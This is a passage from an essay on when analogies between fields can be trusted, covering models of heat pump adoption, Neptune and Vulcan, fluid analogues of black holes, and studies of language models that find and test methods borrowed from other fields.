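Now suppose instead that the households pay no attention to each other. The government offers a subsidy, which starts at zero and rises by £1,000 a year, and each household buys when the subsidy reaches its own threshold. The thresholds follow a logistic distribution with a mean of 10 and a scale of 2, in thousands of pounds. The share of households with a threshold of *θ* or less is then

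*F*(*θ*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*θ* − 10)/2))

In year *t* the subsidy is *t* thousand pounds, so the share of owners is *F*(*t*), which is exactly the same as *x*(*t*). More precise sales figures wouldn't help to tell the two explanations apart, because they predict identical sales. An intervention would:

| Share of households owning a heat pump in year 14 | Contagion | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 0.88 | 0.88 |
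| The government freezes the subsidy in year 10 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Owners stop influencing non-owners in year 10 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

A council that believed in contagion because the model fitted ten years of data perfectly might stop raising the subsidy and pay for open days where owners show off their heat pumps. If the thresholds were the real explanation, sales would stop and the council would have wasted its money.

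The thresholds in this example are convenient, but not unusual. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2006) compares several explanations of how new products spread, including contagion, conformity, learning from other people's results, and an outside driver such as a falling price. The outside-driver explanation can reproduce any rising curve, given suitable thresholds and a suitable driver. A good fit is therefore almost no evidence for it unless somebody has measured the thresholds or the driver separately.

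Young shows that if households act independently and merely put off buying, each with a fixed chance of buying in any year, adoption is fastest at the start and never follows an S-curve, however much the households differ. An S-curve therefore rules out this explanation, but contagion and rising subsidies remain equally plausible.

### Neptune and Vulcan

An analogy can also be right about the mechanism in one case and wrong in the next. By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus did not move quite as Newton's laws predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and sent the position to Johann Galle in Berlin. Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position on the night the letter arrived in 1846.

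Le Verrier then found a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slowly around the sun, slightly faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. In 1859 he proposed that another planet, or a group of asteroids, was orbiting inside Mercury's path. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing such a planet cross the sun, and Le Verrier named it Vulcan.

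This was a good analogy by the standards of the time, and it would have met Bartha's conditions. Both planets strayed from their calculated orbits, gravity clearly explained how an unseen body could disturb an orbit, and nobody knew of a difference between the two cases that would rule out the same explanation. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades but never confirmed a sighting.

In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy without a planet. According to general relativity, an orbit turns by an additional angle each time the planet goes round the sun:

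6πGM / (c²*a*(1 − *e*²))

G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the sun, c the speed of light, *a* the average of the planet's smallest and largest distances from the sun, and *e* a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury, this comes to about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), which was the missing amount. For Uranus, it comes to about 0.002 arcseconds a century, far too little for nineteenth-century astronomers to notice.

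Mercury's closeness to the sun was therefore an important difference between the two cases. Le Verrier could have listed it, but Newton's theory gave him no reason to think it mattered. The discovery of Neptune showed that an unseen planet could disturb an orbit, which nobody doubted, and made the same explanation of Mercury's orbit seem more certain than it was.

Le Verrier's hypothesis was meant to explain the motion, but it also implied that there was a body in a certain part of the sky, which let astronomers discover the error. If he had proposed only "some extra pull near the sun", he could have adjusted the pull to fit the orbit, and astronomers would have had nothing to look for.

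### Whether a fluid can confirm a claim about a black hole

For some targets, we can't check the mechanism by direct observation. In 1974 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint thermal radiation. A black hole with the mass of the sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, so the background radiation that fills the universe would swamp its radiation. *Some considerations on BEC analogue black holes* (2025) notes that direct verification still seems impossible.

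Physicists also have a theoretical reason for doubt. Radiation loses energy as it climbs away from the horizon, the boundary from which light cannot escape, so its waves must have been shorter near the horizon. Hawking's calculation relies on waves that started out shorter than 10⁻³⁵ metres, a scale at which physicists expect their present theories to fail. William Unruh, whom Gryb and colleagues quote, estimated that explaining the radiation one second after a black hole as heavy as the sun forms would take energies e^100,000 times that of the whole universe.

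In 1981 Unruh proposed studying a moving fluid as a stand-in for a black hole. Where a fluid flows faster than sound travels through it, sound cannot escape upstream, much as light cannot escape from a black hole. The equations for sound near such a place can take the same form as Hawking's equations for light, so they predict corresponding radiation made of sound. Physicists call the stand-in a dumb hole, in the sense of mute.

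In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported the effect in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave like a single quantum object. He inferred the radiation from quantum links between pairs of sound particles on either side of the horizon, which nobody could measure at a black hole. The laboratory results are still somewhat uncertain. *A Brief Review of Quantum Tunneling* (2025) mentions another effect that may have influenced what experimenters observed.

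Suppose, however, that the laboratory results are sound. Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg (2017), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that such experiments could confirm Hawking's prediction. Their argument, slightly condensed, runs:

1. A model of the fluid describes it well enough under the conditions of the experiment.
2. Hawking's model describes black holes well enough under the corresponding conditions.
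3. The two models have the same mathematical form.
4. The fluid gives off the predicted radiation.
5. So black holes give off the corresponding radiation.

Physicists who draw this analogy between fluids and black holes appeal to universality as well as to the shared equations. Universality here means that the radiation doesn't depend on the fluid's atoms or, near a black hole, on whatever replaces present theory at the smallest scales. There are theoretical arguments for this, and detecting the radiation in several different media would strengthen them.

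*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich, 2018) replies that the second premise assumes what the experiment is supposed to show. Hawking's model entails radiation, so if physicists already knew that it described black holes, they wouldn't need the fluid experiment. According to the paper, the experiments can confirm that anything the model describes will radiate, but only evidence about black holes can show whether the model describes them.

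Dardashti and colleagues give a version of the argument that doesn't assume the second premise. It uses the claim that small-scale details make no difference to the effect. If this claim makes it more likely both that the fluid radiates and that Hawking's model is right about black holes, then evidence that the fluid radiates raises the probability of the claim, and therefore of Hawking's model. Stephan Hartmann, one of the researchers, gave a comparison in Nautilus' *Can Analogies Reveal the Laws of Physics?* (2018). Smoking causes both yellow fingers and heart disease, so yellow fingers are evidence of heart disease even though they don't cause it.

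As an illustration, suppose X has a 50% probability, and Hawking's model has a 60% chance of being right if X is true and 30% if it is false. Before any experiment, the model's probability is 45%. Suppose also that an experiment has a 90% chance of detecting radiation from the fluid if X is true and 30% if it is false. One detection raises the model's probability to 52.5%, and a second, in a different medium, raises it to 57%. Further detections cannot raise it above 60%, which is the model's probability if X is certain. Dardashti and colleagues prove that support levels off like this quite generally, and conclude that even a very large range of experiments would not be conclusive.

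The whole increase comes from the assumed link between X and black holes. If Hawking's model had a 45% chance of being right whether or not X was true, its probability would still be 45% after a thousand experiments. So the calculation shows what follows if you accept the link, but gives a sceptic no reason to accept it. Crowther and colleagues compare this to a dispute about whether the population of China, taken as a whole, is conscious. Observing thousands of individual people wouldn't settle it, because the two sides disagree about whether a population is relevantly like a person.

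So the dispute depends on how strong the independent arguments for universality are. Gryb and colleagues compared them with Wilson's explanation of critical points and found them weaker. Arguments that allow for many kinds of small-scale physics tend to cover few kinds of black hole, and vice versa. Karim Thébault co-wrote this paper and both papers defending confirmation, so the criticism doesn't come only from opponents of confirmation.

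Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, take a position between the two. They think that Crowther and colleagues ask too much, since by the same standard Galileo could not have inferred mountains on the moon. He had to assume that light travels in straight lines there, which nobody had confirmed. But they think universality adds little. They put more weight on the fluid having a version of the same theoretical problem. The equations for a smooth fluid fail at the scale of atoms, just as Hawking's equations probably fail at very short distances. If the fluid radiates anyway, then in at least one case such a failure does not prevent the radiation.

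This claim is more modest and more convincing. A radiating fluid would be a counterexample to any argument that a derivation which relies on impossible waves must give a wrong prediction. It would weaken one objection to Hawking's prediction without showing what happens near a black hole. Nappo and Cangiotti say that significant confirmation would require other means, such as direct observation.

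Physicists also use cold gases as stand-ins for the expanding universe. *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) argues that these experiments are better justified because the theory linking the gases to the universe, quantum field theory in curved spacetime, is already well tested in cosmology. Crowther and colleagues had disputed this. The theory's main test is the pattern of density variations left over from the early universe, and at least one rival account predicts the same measurable pattern without that theory.

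### Testing a proposed mechanism

Some checks for a shared mechanism take an afternoon and others take years, so it makes sense to do the quick ones first. The heat pump proposal is an example.

The first step is to write out the mapping in full, with a counterpart for each part and cause. If an AI model compares the spread of a product to an epidemic, owners correspond to infected people, non-owners to people who could catch the disease, conversations to contact, and purchases to infections. Nothing obvious corresponds to recovery or immunity. That gap matters if the model recommends something based on either one, such as finding the equivalent of a vaccine against a rival product. If nobody can say what an intervention in the source field corresponds to in the target field, there is no causal claim to test yet.

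The next step is to list the disanalogies and ask whether each one could change the conclusion. In *Dumb Hole Disanalogies*, the philosopher Erik Curiel (2021) lists eleven for the fluid experiments, which he says he came up with "off the cuff". A black hole involves two things, spacetime and a quantum field that moves through it, whereas in a dumb hole the fluid plays both roles. Some high-frequency sound can also travel back out through a dumb hole's horizon, which nothing is supposed to do at a real black hole's. Curiel wants somebody to check that each difference leaves the result intact, though he doesn't conclude that the analogy is useless. For heat pumps, the most important disanalogy is probably that people choose to buy one and pay thousands of pounds for it, whereas nobody chooses to catch a disease. That difference suggests looking at prices and subsidies.

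Then derive a prediction that a rival explanation doesn't make. Young provides one for contagion. If each household has its own fixed rates of hearing about heat pumps from owners and from outside sources, the ratio

(d*x*/d*t*) / (*x*(1 − *x*))

can fall or stay constant over time, but it cannot rise. A clear rise in the sales figures would therefore count against this kind of contagion, whereas the threshold model could accommodate it. A constant ratio wouldn't prove contagion, since the thresholds in the example produce one too. A map of owners may also be less informative than it looks. Contagion predicts clusters, but neighbours tend to have similar houses and incomes, so they might buy at similar times without ever discussing it. It would be more useful to ask buyers whether they knew an owner beforehand and compare their answers with those of similar households that haven't bought.

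If the proposal is still plausible, an intervention can test it. The government could freeze the subsidy in some randomly chosen towns and let it rise in others. The choice should be random because towns where sales were already slowing would fall behind under either explanation. If the result fell between the two predictions, such as 70% ownership in the frozen towns in year 14, neither mechanism alone would explain it, and both might be at work.

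Researchers can't always intervene. Astronomers could not move Uranus, but Galle's observation of Neptune was still convincing because few other explanations would have predicted a planet in that spot. Sometimes an event outside researchers' control is nearly as good as an experiment, such as a budget dispute that halts a subsidy for reasons unrelated to sales.

A final test is to find where the analogy breaks down. The Black-Scholes equation becomes unreliable when share prices jump, or when traders cannot buy and sell fast enough to cancel their risk. A pipe has no counterpart to either problem, so anyone who knew the equation only through heat would have no warning. If the source and target share a mechanism, their failures should correspond. Diseases spread poorly among people who rarely meet, so if heat pumps spread by contagion, isolated farms should be slow to get them. If those farms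 buy them as fast as everyone else, even though their owners seldom talk to anybody who has one, households are probably not copying each other.

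## Connections between fields that can be checked by calculation

A researcher who borrows only a method from another field, and makes no claim about causes, can run it on the new problem and compare its answer with one obtained another way. By contrast, finding out whether households install heat pumps because their neighbours have them could take years. The strongest evidence for trusting connections found by language models comes from cases where only a method is borrowed.

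Methods borrowed from other fields have often been useful. *Same Problem, Different Field* (Kulikowski, 2026) mentions epidemic forecasters who adopted weather forecasters' method of feeding new observations into a running forecast, and radio astronomers who adopted an imaging technique that beat their standard one in simulations. But opportunities to borrow are hard to see when fields use different vocabularies. Network scientists compute "eigenvector centrality", search engines compute "PageRank", librarians compute a journal's "Eigenfactor", and sports analysts compute a team's strength. A search for any one of these terms won't find the others, even though the computation is the same. Each item's score depends on the scores of the items linked to it, so a journal ranks highly if highly ranked journals cite it, and a team ranks highly if it beats highly ranked teams.

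### Matching papers by what they compute

Kulikowski built a search that ignores the vocabulary. It works as follows:

1. Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model from Anthropic, describes what a paper computes and how, in about 100 words. It must not name the field or any standard method. Instead of naming PageRank, for example, it would describe a random walk on a network, with occasional jumps, and the share of time that the walk spends at each point.
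2. The model also labels the paper by such things as the kind of data (a matrix, a graph, a sequence) and the goal (prediction, optimisation, control).
3. An ordinary word-matching program compares the descriptions and labels, and ranks pairs of papers from different fields.
4. A filter can discard pairs whose labels disagree, and a person checks the rest.

To test it, Kulikowski collected 109 papers covering 18 methods that researchers already knew how to move between fields. Some were decoys, papers from the same fields that used different mathematics. Of the 5,812 possible pairs of papers from different fields, 210 were true matches.

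The main measure was average precision, which rewards a search for putting true matches near the top of its list. If there are *R* true matches and the *i*-th of them appears at rank *rᵢ*, then

average precision = (1/*R*) · Σ *i*/*rᵢ*

If two true matches are at ranks 1 and 4, for example, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. A random ordering of these pairs would score about 0.04. Matching the papers' abstracts scored 0.222, matching the model's descriptions 0.513, and matching the descriptions together with the labels 0.557. SPECTER, a program trained on citations between papers, scored only 0.095 on the abstracts, because papers mostly cite others in their own field.

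The search matched some papers from distant fields. For example, it paired a political science paper on estimating politicians' positions from their votes with a paper on recommending products. Both papers use a large, mostly empty table of people's choices to infer a few hidden dimensions that explain those choices.

Requiring four of the labels to agree makes the results more reliable but discards most of the true matches. Of the 1,000 highest-ranked pairs, 183 were true matches. The filter left about 33 pairs, of which 31 were true.

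These scores measure how well the search finds known matches. They also depend on how finely one divides methods. On a larger collection, scores were lower when Anthropic's more capable Opus wrote the descriptions than when Haiku did, apparently because Opus drew finer distinctions, which may well have been correct, and so separated papers that Kulikowski had put in the same family.

A coarse description can also omit the detail that makes a borrowed method fail, as the word "waves" did in the earthquake proposal. A short calculation would still have caught that mistake by showing that there were no measurable delays between electrodes for the algorithm to fit.

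### Changing the field or changing the mathematics

The descriptions might have worked because their new wording still revealed the field. To test this, Kulikowski chose ten papers, each using a different method, and had another Anthropic model, Sonnet, rewrite each one twice. One version moved the paper to a new field but kept the computation, and the other changed the computation but kept the field, topic and data. The test is similar to reordering the alphabet in a letter puzzle, but it uses real science.

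| Average similarity to the original | New field, same computation | Same field, new computation |
|---|---|---|
| Model's descriptions and labels | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Abstracts | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The descriptions changed more when the computation changed than when the field did, while the abstracts changed slightly more when the field did. The two methods differed in the expected direction for eight of the ten papers.

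This is good evidence that the search matches papers by their computation, although ten papers is a small sample and both models come from the same company, so they may phrase things similarly. The evidence also comes from a model that was clearly instructed to ignore the field. GPT-4 often chose the story with the familiar setting even when the prompt told it to compare messages, so the instruction alone probably doesn't guarantee the result. Here the model described each paper separately, with no distracting alternative in view, and a simple program made the comparison, so the model never had to choose between two papers.

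### Searching where nobody knows the answers

A more realistic test used 501 papers, most of which Kulikowski had not sorted into families. The program ranked 82,786 pairs of papers from different fields. Three Anthropic models then read the abstracts of the 30 highest-ranked pairs that were not in the original test set and voted on whether each pair shared a computation. They accepted eight, including three of the top five, and none of 30 random pairs.

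A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and a list of 30 with eight leads in it is worth an afternoon of a researcher's time. But some of the leads are not very surprising. The top pair was a paper on tracking spacecraft and one on estimating an object's orientation, and the second was two papers on measuring the strength of different frequencies in a signal. A more distant pair connected cooperation in evolutionary games with competition in financial markets, and one of the three judges rejected it.

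Eight in 30 is not a hit rate, because the judges saw only abstracts, and the first experiment had just shown that abstracts are a poor guide to what a paper computes. An abstract may mention a Kalman filter, a standard way of tracking something from noisy measurements, but not whether the noise meets the filter's assumptions. The judges accepted 20 of 23 known matches mixed in with the other pairs, so they seldom missed a genuine one. It is harder to tell how often they accepted a false one, because random pairs are easy to reject and the errors that matter would come from pairs that look alike but compute different things.

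### Four methods put to work

Kulikowski also carried out four transfers in full. The most instructive one concerns the antibiotic vancomycin. Patients' bodies absorb and remove a drug at different speeds, and a doctor usually has only a few blood measurements to go on. It helps to know how these speeds vary among patients in general. A specialist program called NPAG represents that variation by a small set of typical patients, each with a weight. If typical patient *k* has characteristics *θₖ* and weight *wₖ*, the probability of the measurements *yᵢ* from real patient *i* is

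P(*yᵢ*) = Σₖ *wₖ* · P(*yᵢ* | *θₖ*)

NPAG looks for the typical patients and weights that maximize the joint probability of everyone's measurements. In the formula, *y* need not be a drug concentration. Astronomers and machine-learning researchers solve the same problem when they find which mixture of types best explains noisy data, and they have free, standard programs for it.

Kulikowski wrote a standard solver in about sixty lines of code and ran it on example data from the laboratory that makes NPAG. The data came from 20 people who had taken a different antibiotic, rifapentine.

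| Estimate | Standard solver | NPAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance (litres per hour) | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Elimination rate (per hour) | 0.0475 | 0.0514 |
| Volume (litres) | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| Number of typical patients | 15 | 18 |

Clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug in an hour, matters most for dosing, and the two programs differ on it by only 2.5%. That figure somewhat overstates how well they agree. Clearance is the elimination rate multiplied by the volume of distribution, and the solver's rate is about 8% lower than NPAG's while its volume is about 6% higher, so the two differences largely cancel. The programs are clearly doing the same job, and small differences are expected because the solver searched a fixed grid of candidates, whereas NPAG refines its grid as it runs.

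The other transfers were simpler:

- Economists often estimate what would have happened without a policy. A method that online shops use to predict missing ratings cut the error of a standard economic method by 69%. The data were artificial, however, and had the simple structure that the ratings method assumes.
- Geologists estimate what lies between their measuring points by a technique called kriging. A standard machine-learning solver reproduced its predictions, and also recovered a setting that geologists fit by hand.
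- Linguists count the fewest single-letter changes that turn one word into another. A program that biologists use to align DNA or protein sequences gives exactly the same count if every change costs one point.

In all four cases, researchers had already established that the methods were equivalent. Kulikowski had traced the vancomycin connection through citations and deliberately put the paper in the test set. None of the four was among the eight pairs that the judges accepted. The transfers show how to verify a lead and that doing so can take little effort, but not how many of the new leads would pass.

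### A toolkit that does the arithmetic

A language model that finds the right method can still make mistakes in using it. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes writing a theoretical physics paper with Claude's help. He says the work took two weeks instead of the usual year, but Claude was sloppy enough that he needed his own expertise to judge whether its work was right.

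Schwartz's next project, described in *BootLoops* (2026), uses a toolkit of programs from particle physics, number theory, statistics and computer science. Claude draws on its knowledge of many fields to decide which methods might suit a problem, runs the programs and writes new ones where none exist. But "the programs compute every number and symbol", so a mistake in Claude's own arithmetic can't get into the answer.

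One of the transfers brought a technique for predicting particle collisions into statistics. The predictions require Feynman integrals, which come in families of thousands or even millions. The integrals in a family contain the same factors raised to different whole-number powers. Integration by parts gives equations that connect these integrals, so physicists compute a few "master integrals" and get the rest by algebra.

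Statisticians face similar integrals when they compare hypotheses. The evidence for a hypothesis is the probability it gives the data, averaged over whatever the hypothesis leaves unknown. Suppose that a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses, and one hypothesis is that the coin has some unknown probability *x* of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. For *a* heads and *b* tails, the evidence is

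I(*a*, *b*) = ∫₀¹ *x*ᵃ(1 − *x*)ᵇ d*x*

The powers are now the numbers of heads and tails. Integration by parts gives

(*a* + 1) · I(*a*, *b* + 1) = (*b* + 1) · I(*a* + 1, *b*)

and since *x* and 1 − *x* add up to 1, we also have I(*a*, *b*) = I(*a* + 1, *b*) + I(*a*, *b* + 1). Combining the two equations gives a rule for adding one more head or one more tail:

I(*a* + 1, *b*) = I(*a*, *b*) · (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2)

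I(*a*, *b* + 1) = I(*a*, *b*) · (*b* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 2)

The only master integral is I(0, 0), which equals 1. Adding eight heads multiplies it by 1/2, 2/3 and so on up to 8/9, which gives 1/9. Adding two tails multiplies that by 1/10 and then 2/11, so the evidence is exactly 1/495. A fair coin gives the same sequence of tosses a probability of 1/1024. This sequence is therefore 1024/495, or about 2.1, times as probable if the coin has an unknown bias as it is if the coin is fair.

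Nobody needs particle physics to toss coins, but the same approach works on harder problems. Biologists infer from DNA how species descended from common ancestors. Four species can form three different unrooted family trees, each with five branches of unknown length. Under a simple model in which every change from one DNA base to another is equally likely, the evidence for a tree is again an integral of factors raised to counts:

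Z = ∫ Πₚ *f*ₚ(*x*₁, …, *x*₅)^(*N*ₚ) d*x*₁ … d*x*₅

Each *x* depends on the length of one branch, *f*ₚ is the probability of a pattern of bases across the four species, and *N*ₚ is the number of times the pattern occurs in the DNA.

For thirty years biologists have estimated such integrals by random sampling, with error bars that are themselves estimates. Schwartz reports that the physicists' programs work on these integrals without modification and give exact fractions. If two trees are tied, the exact method returns identical fractions, while sampling could never establish the tie. The computation required rises steeply with the number of species. The exact fractions are for trees of four or five species, under models with similar symmetries and a particular assumption about branch lengths.

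### How far a matching answer can be trusted

Schwartz accepts a formula for a Feynman integral only if it matches a separate numerical calculation to at least thirty digits, at points not used to derive the formula. Formulas for thirty integrals have met this standard. Fifteen of them agree with previously published formulas, and the other fifteen appear to be new.

Two unrelated numbers would match to thirty digits by chance about once in 10³⁰ tries. But a wrong answer can still pass the test if both calculations start from the same mistake in stating the problem, or if a program has a bug. Schwartz warns that a program can silently skip part of a search and then report that the search was complete, and recommends hiding known targets in the search to see whether the program finds them.

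In practice, software bugs limit how far a passed test can be trusted. Suppose that only 1% of a model's proposals are sound and that 90% of the sound ones pass the test. If one unsound proposal in a million also passes, a proposal that passes is about 99.99% likely to be sound. If bugs let through one unsound proposal in a thousand, the figure falls to about 90%. A good calculation can therefore make up for a model whose proposals are mostly unsound.

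Even ordinary arithmetic can go badly wrong. Schwartz gives the example of a sequence that starts with 2 and −4 and continues by the rule

*x*ₙ₊₁ = 111 − 1130/*x*ₙ + 3000/(*x*ₙ · *x*ₙ₋₁)

The correct value of *x*₁₀₀ is very close to 6. A computer working with 16 digits returns 100, and so does one working with 50, because each step multiplies the rounding error by about 17. Comparing the two results wouldn't reveal the mistake. The toolkit attaches a guaranteed error bound to every number. At 16 digits the bound becomes infinite, which shows the user that the answer is worthless, and the program repeats the calculation with more digits.

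### What exact answers leave open

None of these precautions help if the equations describe the target badly. In the coin example, if we assume that a biased coin can only favour heads, so *x* lies between 0.5 and 1, the data become 1981/495, or about 4.0, times as probable under bias as under fairness. Both fractions are exact, but statisticians often treat a ratio below three as barely worth mentioning, so the starting assumption decides whether the result is worth mentioning. The family trees have the same weakness, because real DNA doesn't change from each base to every other equally often.

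Even if the standard solver matched NPAG perfectly, both could still give poor doses to patients whose bodies handle the drug in a way the equations leave out. To detect this, someone has to compare the predictions with new patients' blood tests.

A correct connection may still not matter to specialists. According to the summary that opens Schwartz (2026), *Claude-shaped science*, Claude found connections from the toolkit to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. These were "often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first", so Schwartz worked with specialists to steer the toolkit towards questions that mattered to them.

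A correct connection can be unremarkable. If random sampling shows that one family tree is a thousand times better supported than its rivals, give or take a few percent, a biologist gains nothing from the exact fraction. More digits matter when a decision depends on them. American law limits ozone in outdoor air to 70 parts per billion, and the official calculation drops digits at several steps, so whether a monitoring site near the limit passes can depend on the last digit. Schwartz proposes redoing the whole calculation exactly to see how much difference the dropped digits make. That could settle whether a site complies with the rule, but it wouldn't show that the air there is safe to breathe.

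A program written for Feynman integrals was central to answering a question about random walks that specialists had been asking for decades. In 1939 the mathematician G. N. Watson found a formula for an integral that describes how often a random walk on a cubic grid returns to its starting point, if the walker moves equally fast in all three directions. Nobody knew whether a similar formula existed for three different speeds. All the known formulas multiply together two complete elliptic integrals. Each of these satisfies a differential equation of order 2, so their product satisfies one of order 4. Schwartz reports a proof that the general integral satisfies no equation below order 5, and that for general speeds its order-5 equation doesn't break into simpler ones, so no formula of this kind exists. Anyone can check the key identity in the proof by differentiation, without trusting a language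 model.

The toolkit's best-known result outside physics concerns tropical forests. The ecologist Stephen Hubbell had proposed that chance alone might explain the changing mix of tree species in a forest, with no species having an advantage in births, deaths or migration. In 2005 Rampal Etienne wrote down a formula for testing this against tree counts. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the formula took too much computing to use at scale until Claude came across it while looking for problems outside physics at Schwartz's request. Applied to censuses from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, the calculation indicated that the mix of species changes 4.5 times faster than Hubbell's theory allows.

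This result is far more interesting than an exact fraction for a coin because it bears on how forests work. Zinner points out that ecologists had other ways to test the theory, and the result doesn't show which of the lottery's assumptions is wrong. Some species may have an advantage over others, or a run of dry years may have favoured different trees at different times. Ecologists will have to test these possible causes in the forest.

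## Whether ideas drawn from analogies work, and whether the good ones can be picked in advance

One success in ecology doesn't show how many other analogies would fail. The best evidence on that comes from two Stanford studies that share an author, James Zou. In both, language models borrowed ideas from other fields, and the researchers tested some of the resulting ideas against existing methods.

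### What an explicit analogy adds

The earthquake proposal came from Shen and colleagues, who prompt a model twice. The model first maps the biomedical problem onto another field, then uses that mapping to search the field for a published method.

They compared this with two simpler requests. One asked the model to name other fields and search them for useful methods, without any mapping. The other just asked for a solution. The 50 test problems came from papers that used an analogy from outside biomedicine, and the researchers removed any hints about the analogy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each proposed 50 solutions to every problem with each method.

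Without a mapping, the models often repeated themselves. Shen and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection contains. A hundred ideas would score from 1, if they were all identical, to 100, if they had nothing in common. For each problem, the 150 solutions from the three models scored 5.8 on average with the plain request, 8.3 with the search of other fields, and about 16 with explicit analogies.

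The analogies also led to more solutions that nobody seemed to have tried on the problem before. To check this, a program searched the literature, and a language model read the ten closest papers and decided whether each idea was new. It judged 50% to 69% of the analogy-based solutions new, depending on which model had proposed them, compared with 22% to 38% from the search of other fields and less than 9% from the plain request. These percentages are rough, because the same judge agreed with experts only about 60% of the time on 98 ideas the experts had already rated, although the experts agreed with each other no more often than that.

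Four biomedical AI researchers then judged 50 pairs of solutions, each with one from an explicit analogy and one from the search of other fields. They considered the analogy-based solution more novel in 78% of their votes, but called it a reasonable approach in only 67%, against 86% for the other solution. The standard for a reasonable approach was lenient, because the instructions described an unreasonable solution as nonsensical, irrelevant or clearly inapplicable, and allowed for ideas that would need some modification.

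The raters also disagreed about which of the analogy-based solutions were reasonable. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.155, compared with 0.416 for the other solutions. If a laboratory asked two colleagues to weed out the senseless analogies, they might produce quite different lists.

### Four problems with one idea each

Shen and colleagues went on to implement an analogy-based solution to each of four problems, with a coding agent writing most of the software.

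| Problem | Analogy | Borrowed method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how individual cells respond to a drug | Consumers respond differently to the same economic policy | Finite mixture models, which divide a population into types | Error in the predicted range of responses fell from 1.65 to 0.13 |
| Finding which signals between cells have an effect | A radio receiver picks out a signal from background noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.248 on the main accuracy measure, better than all 14 existing methods |
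| Measuring how one side of a mouse's brain influences the other | Local traffic hides the traffic between two networks | PCMCI, a statistical search for causal links in data over time | Correlation of 0.729 with the published method's estimates |
| Predicting the effects of short synthetic strands of DNA or RNA | A chess piece is worth more on some squares than on others | Piece-square tables from chess programs | Beat a simple linear model in 11 of 12 tests |

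The drug result is a large improvement, but the borrowed method didn't achieve it alone. The mixture model predicted the average response poorly, scoring 0.08 on a measure where the existing model scored 0.47. So the researchers used the existing model to predict the average and the mixture model to predict how cells vary around it. This combination scored 0.45 on the average response and had the very low error shown in the table.

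The brain result is less clearly an improvement. The high correlation between PCMCI's estimates and the published method's shows only that the two methods mostly agree. They also did about equally well at predicting a mouse's decisions after researchers disturbed its brain, with correlations of 0.335 for PCMCI and 0.317 for the published method. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero, so these data don't establish that either method predicts the decisions.

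The chess idea did well against a deliberately simple model. With extra features, it also matched or beat the best published score on two of the six datasets under both ways of splitting the data for testing. The margins were small, such as 0.79 against 0.78. On the hardest dataset, it scored 0.23 in one of the tests, compared with 0.42 for the best published model.

The four cases from Shen and colleagues show that an explicit analogy can lead to something useful, but not what share of such ideas work. If four randomly chosen ideas had all worked, a hit rate below 47% would have been unlikely, since it would produce that result less than one time in twenty. Because the researchers instead implemented one promising idea per problem, the results are compatible with a hit rate of a half or of one in a hundred. The successes also vary widely, from a thirteenfold drop in error to rough agreement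 with a method biologists already had.

### More original ideas, but no more useful ones

Xu and colleagues gave five models from Chinese companies 12 tasks, ranging from finding genes with spatial patterns to planning a spacecraft's route to Saturn. In every task, a computer could run the proposed program and score it. They collected 112 proposals for each combination of model, task and prompt.

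They used the three requests from the earlier study and added a fourth, which names a field and asks for one paper with one mechanism to transplant. In the version they favour, they tell the model very little about the task. In one description of the gene task, they told it only that the samples lie on a grid and that the aim is to rank features by how closely their variation follows the grid. They were applying Campbell's idea of blind variation, and hoped that a model with less information would be less likely to fall back on the usual methods.

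To measure originality, another language model sorted the proposals into groups that expressed the same idea. If *g* of *n* proposals share an idea, each of them scores

originality = 1 − log *g* / log *n*

An idea that appears once scores 1. With 112 proposals, an idea that appears ten times scores 0.51, and if all 112 are the same, each scores 0.

Utility measures how far a proposal improves on an existing method:

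utility = (proposal's score − baseline score) / (best score − baseline score)

A utility of 0.5 means that the program got halfway from the baseline to the best score, which is the highest that any proposal reached on the task. A proposal that does worse than the baseline gets 0.

| Request | Average utility of the top 1% | Average originality of all proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.530 ± 0.050 | 0.598 ± 0.020 |
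| Search other fields | 0.531 ± 0.045 | 0.871 ± 0.012 |
| Explicit analogy | 0.508 ± 0.050 | 0.914 ± 0.007 |
| Transplant, full task description | 0.524 ± 0.043 | 0.926 ± 0.004 |
| Transplant, limited description | 0.571 ± 0.041 | 0.955 ± 0.002 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which estimate how much each average would vary if the researchers repeated the study. The analogy request scored 0.022 lower on utility than the plain one. If we treat the two averages as independent, the standard error of that difference is √(0.050² + 0.050²), or about 0.071, so the difference could easily be due to chance. There could also be a real effect, since the data are compatible with analogies making the best proposals anywhere from 0.16 worse to 0.12 better. The researchers used the same tasks for every request, so comparing the scores task by task might narrow that range.

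The difference in originality is about fifteen times its standard error, so asking for analogies clearly produced more varied proposals. But there is no sign that the best of them worked any better. The limited description had the highest utility in the table, but its score is within the margin of error of the plain request's score.

These results give a team no reason to ask for analogies if it wants a good program and can run 112 candidates. A team that has already tried the usual approaches may have a reason, because a plain request will mostly return ideas it has already tested. The utility figures cover only the best proposals, roughly one in each batch of 112, so neither team can use them to estimate how many of the others would fail.

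### Whether the analogy caused the gain

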